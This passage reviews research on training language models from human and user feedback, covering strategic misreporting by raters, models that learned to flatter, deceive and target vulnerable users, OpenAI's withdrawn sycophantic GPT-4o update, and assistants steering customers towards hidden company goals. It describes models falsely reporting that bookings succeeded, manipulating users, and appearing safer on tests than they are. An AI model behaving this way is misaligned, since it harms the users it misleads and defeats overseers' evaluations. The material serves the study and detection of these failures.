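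Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study teachers who answer comparisons in whatever way gets them the final policy they like best. Each teacher's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and the developer wants the highest average reward. They show that teachers can game both a method that maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward and MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off group.

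In the first example, answer A has 0.5 of each of two features, while answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Teacher 1 cares only about the first feature and teacher 2 only about the second. Teacher 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first.

| Reports | Answer | Teacher 1's reported reward | Teacher 2's reported reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
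| Both honest | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both honest | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Teacher 1 lies | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teacher 1 lies | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the program's choice from A to B, which raises teacher 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves teacher 2 with a reward of 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because it makes teacher 1 look like the worst-off teacher under A.

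The damage can be much greater. Suppose one teacher gets a tiny benefit from B, while the others get a large benefit from A and none from B. B also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout. If the first teacher pretends to care intensely about the layout, the program can choose B, and the others lose their large benefit so that the first teacher can get a tiny one.

Preventing such lies altogether also greatly limits the average reward a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with M teachers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/M of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. Their proof uses a theorem from voting theory by Allan Gibbard, which shows that a strategyproof rule that may choose at random must be a lottery over rules that always follow one particular teacher and rules that only ever choose between the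 same two answers.

Suppose ten teachers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 to everyone. Choosing the second choice would give an average reward of almost 1. A random dictatorship never chooses it and averages about 0.1. If there were many possible answers, a rule restricted to two fixed answers would include the shared second choice only by luck.

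### Taking the median of the teachers' weights

The median escapes this result in the example with 2, 3 and 7 because the settings lie on a line and each teacher has one ideal point. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to answers with many features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. For each teacher, it finds the feature weights that make that teacher's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
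2. It works out a range of other weights that are also consistent with the teacher's choices.
3. It takes the median weight for each feature across the teachers, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

The method also assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. If three teachers weight a feature at +1, +1 and −1, the mean is positive, but the third teacher can make it negative by reporting −5. The median stays at +1. In practice, features are often linked. For example, more thorough answers are usually longer.

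Even under this assumption the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the program has to estimate the weights from noisy choices and may get a sign wrong. With d features and n comparisons from each teacher, the guarantees are, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{gain from lying}\;\lesssim\;\kappa_m\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\qquad\quad \text{loss of average reward}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}}+\kappa^{\star}M\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

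The number $\kappa_m$ is small if teacher m's comparisons cover every policy the program might choose, and $\kappa^\star$ is small if all the teachers' comparisons cover the best policy. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per teacher halves the most anyone can gain by lying. Teachers may still exaggerate a weight to make sure the program gets its sign right, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken the guarantee on average reward.

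The factor M in the last term comes from using the median. If the number of teachers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same, so the total rises eightfold. Volunteers such as the viewers of *Twitch Plays Robotics* rarely supply that many.

The other term, $\sqrt{d/M}$, is supposed to shrink as more teachers join, because the proof treats the median of many teachers' weights as close to their mean. That holds if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If all the teachers are honest, and two thirds give a feature a weight of +1 while the rest give it −5, the mean is −1 but the median is +1. The program then gets that feature wrong however many teachers it has. A rule that ignores exaggeration must also ignore some sincere strong feelings, because the two look the same in the data.

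These results are theoretical, but a 2025 study found that a single user's feedback could change what a language model tells everyone.

### Learning which users are easy to please

Taking a median helps only if several teachers judge the same behaviour. In a conversation with a chat assistant, the user is usually the only judge, and may sincerely give a thumbs up to bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings.

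The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The same model played most of the users, though GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in conversations about whether to try something risky. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing to compare two answers to the same question.

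| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes a problem, such as gambling | Supporting the habit | To encourage it |
| The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| The user is unsure about trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |
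| The user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except sometimes when giving advice about risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Training also made Gemma-2 models of three sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

In those runs every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. For the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues also trained models on mixed populations. Most users rewarded good advice, but a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage those habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the profiles did not say that the user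 was gullible, so other differences between the profiles were enough for the model to distinguish the two groups.

The model could treat users differently because their profiles were part of its input. Suppose most users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 3, while the vulnerable 2% rate honest advice 7 and encouragement 9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 3.12 |
| Honest with everyone | 7.98 |
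| Encourage only the vulnerable users | 8.02 |

The targeted policy gets the highest average rating, but it leads the honest policy by only 0.04 points. A developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm.

The way the program chose its training examples may have strengthened the effect. Only 6.25% of conversations became positive examples. If the program ranked all the conversations together and the 2% with vulnerable users got the highest ratings, they could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples.

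Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that misled

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

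Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Training on exploitable ratings often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Filtering worked better. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before they became training examples. The four versions of this filter that Williams and colleagues tried often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter usually missed. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful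 behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't help either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

The experiment had no real users, and its ratings came from models instructed to reward bad behaviour, so it can't show how common such ratings are. Some of its conditions were also artificial, such as a booking tool that never worked. The finding about the 2% requires only the much weaker assumptions that a few real users reward harmful replies and that something in the conversation shows who they are.

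Llama-3-8B is now an old and weak model, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a related effect in the somewhat newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience of 20 characters preferred. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in most cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

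The largest reported increase in disinformation was in Qwen's social media posts, where it rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Under the same training method, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The experiment supports the general claim that training for approval can reduce honesty. It doesn't test whether models learn to treat vulnerable readers differently, because the models were given the product, candidate or news story but no information about the reader.

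### Ratings from real users

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after seeing a similar problem with real users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

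The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both explanations are early and come from the company itself. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

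OpenAI's checks did not stop the problem before release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it now calls wrong. The trial with users counted thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well in it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when such trials look good.

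The two accounts describe a change in how the model treated users in general. Neither reports that it singled out vulnerable people, which the model trained on simulated users did.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured the effect of user reactions more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart (a "Love" reaction). They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted reaction no weight, a small weight or a larger one. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%.

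In the detailed results, scores for helpfulness and safety both fell as the weight on hearts increased, though the smaller weight had little effect on helpfulness. The introduction nevertheless describes the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", although the abstract mentions the need for careful balancing. Training too heavily for hearts also produced a chatbot that kept ending its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users rarely reward a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. Filtering the training data improved this only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

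Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, often in conversations where people were bonding with it. The few people who reacted had a large influence on the responses everyone else got, as with the crowds that trained Cobot and the Twitch robots. The study did not test whether the chatbot behaved differently with vulnerable users.

### Manipulation on an operator's instructions

A model can also exploit vulnerable people because someone tells it to. Jiang, Li and colleagues measured this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), with 15 models acting as customer assistants for fictional companies. The companies' hidden instructions gave the models a goal, such as persuading an airline passenger to accept a $150 voucher when a $420 refund was available. None of the models learned from customers' ratings during the experiment.

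For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers asked the model 20 times which of two options it recommended. They kept the case only if the model clearly favoured one, and made the other option the company's goal. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two language models labelled the 619,600 replies, and their combined labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of the replies where the annotators agreed with each other.

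The table shows how often selected models steered customers towards the company's goal. The first column covers replies with no goal in the instructions.

| Model | No goal | Goal | Goal, told to hide it | Goal, with points for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, pooled | 13.9% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% | 80.0% |
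| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 10.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

GPT-6.1-sol, the newest GPT model in the test, almost never followed the company's goal, while the other 14 models all did so to some extent. This shows that a current model can refuse this kind of instruction. The experiment did not test how the model would respond to training on users' ratings, which, unlike an instruction, changes the model's parameters.

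Steering a customer is not always exploitation, since an assistant may simply argue that the voucher is a good deal. Jiang and colleagues therefore also counted replies that used the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure. If e is the share of such replies, the targeting effect is

$$\tau=\bigl(e^{\text{vulnerable}}_{\text{goal}}-e^{\text{vulnerable}}_{\text{no goal}}\bigr)-\bigl(e^{\text{control}}_{\text{goal}}-e^{\text{control}}_{\text{no goal}}\bigr)$$

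For example, if the goal raised the share from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 3% to 11% for those with plenty, the effect would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

In the nine open models, the effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for those who said they were anxious. In Gemini-3.6-Flash, the effects were 21.6 and 19.4 points. But having nobody to ask for advice made no difference in the open models, and customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to be exploited than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money, and advised one of them against buying the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

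Twelve of the 15 models targeted anxious or poor customers, although the experiment had not trained them to. They could therefore already recognise a vulnerable person and adapt the pitch. Training on ratings, as in the experiment with simulated users, would only have to reward them for doing so.

Someone who sees only the conversation can often detect the exploitation. The best detector, trained on replies from the open models, classified 83% of steering replies correctly when it could also read the customer's message. It was much worse at telling whether the company had asked for the steering. When the instructions told the assistant to hide the goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did only slightly better than chance on models they had not seen. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data improved their performance considerably.

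Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote but not what customers then did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both, in experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

People may not notice that they have been manipulated. In a 2026 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues describe, advisers based on GPT-4o with a hidden objective increased participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Training a shared model on those ratings would have rewarded it for misleading participants.
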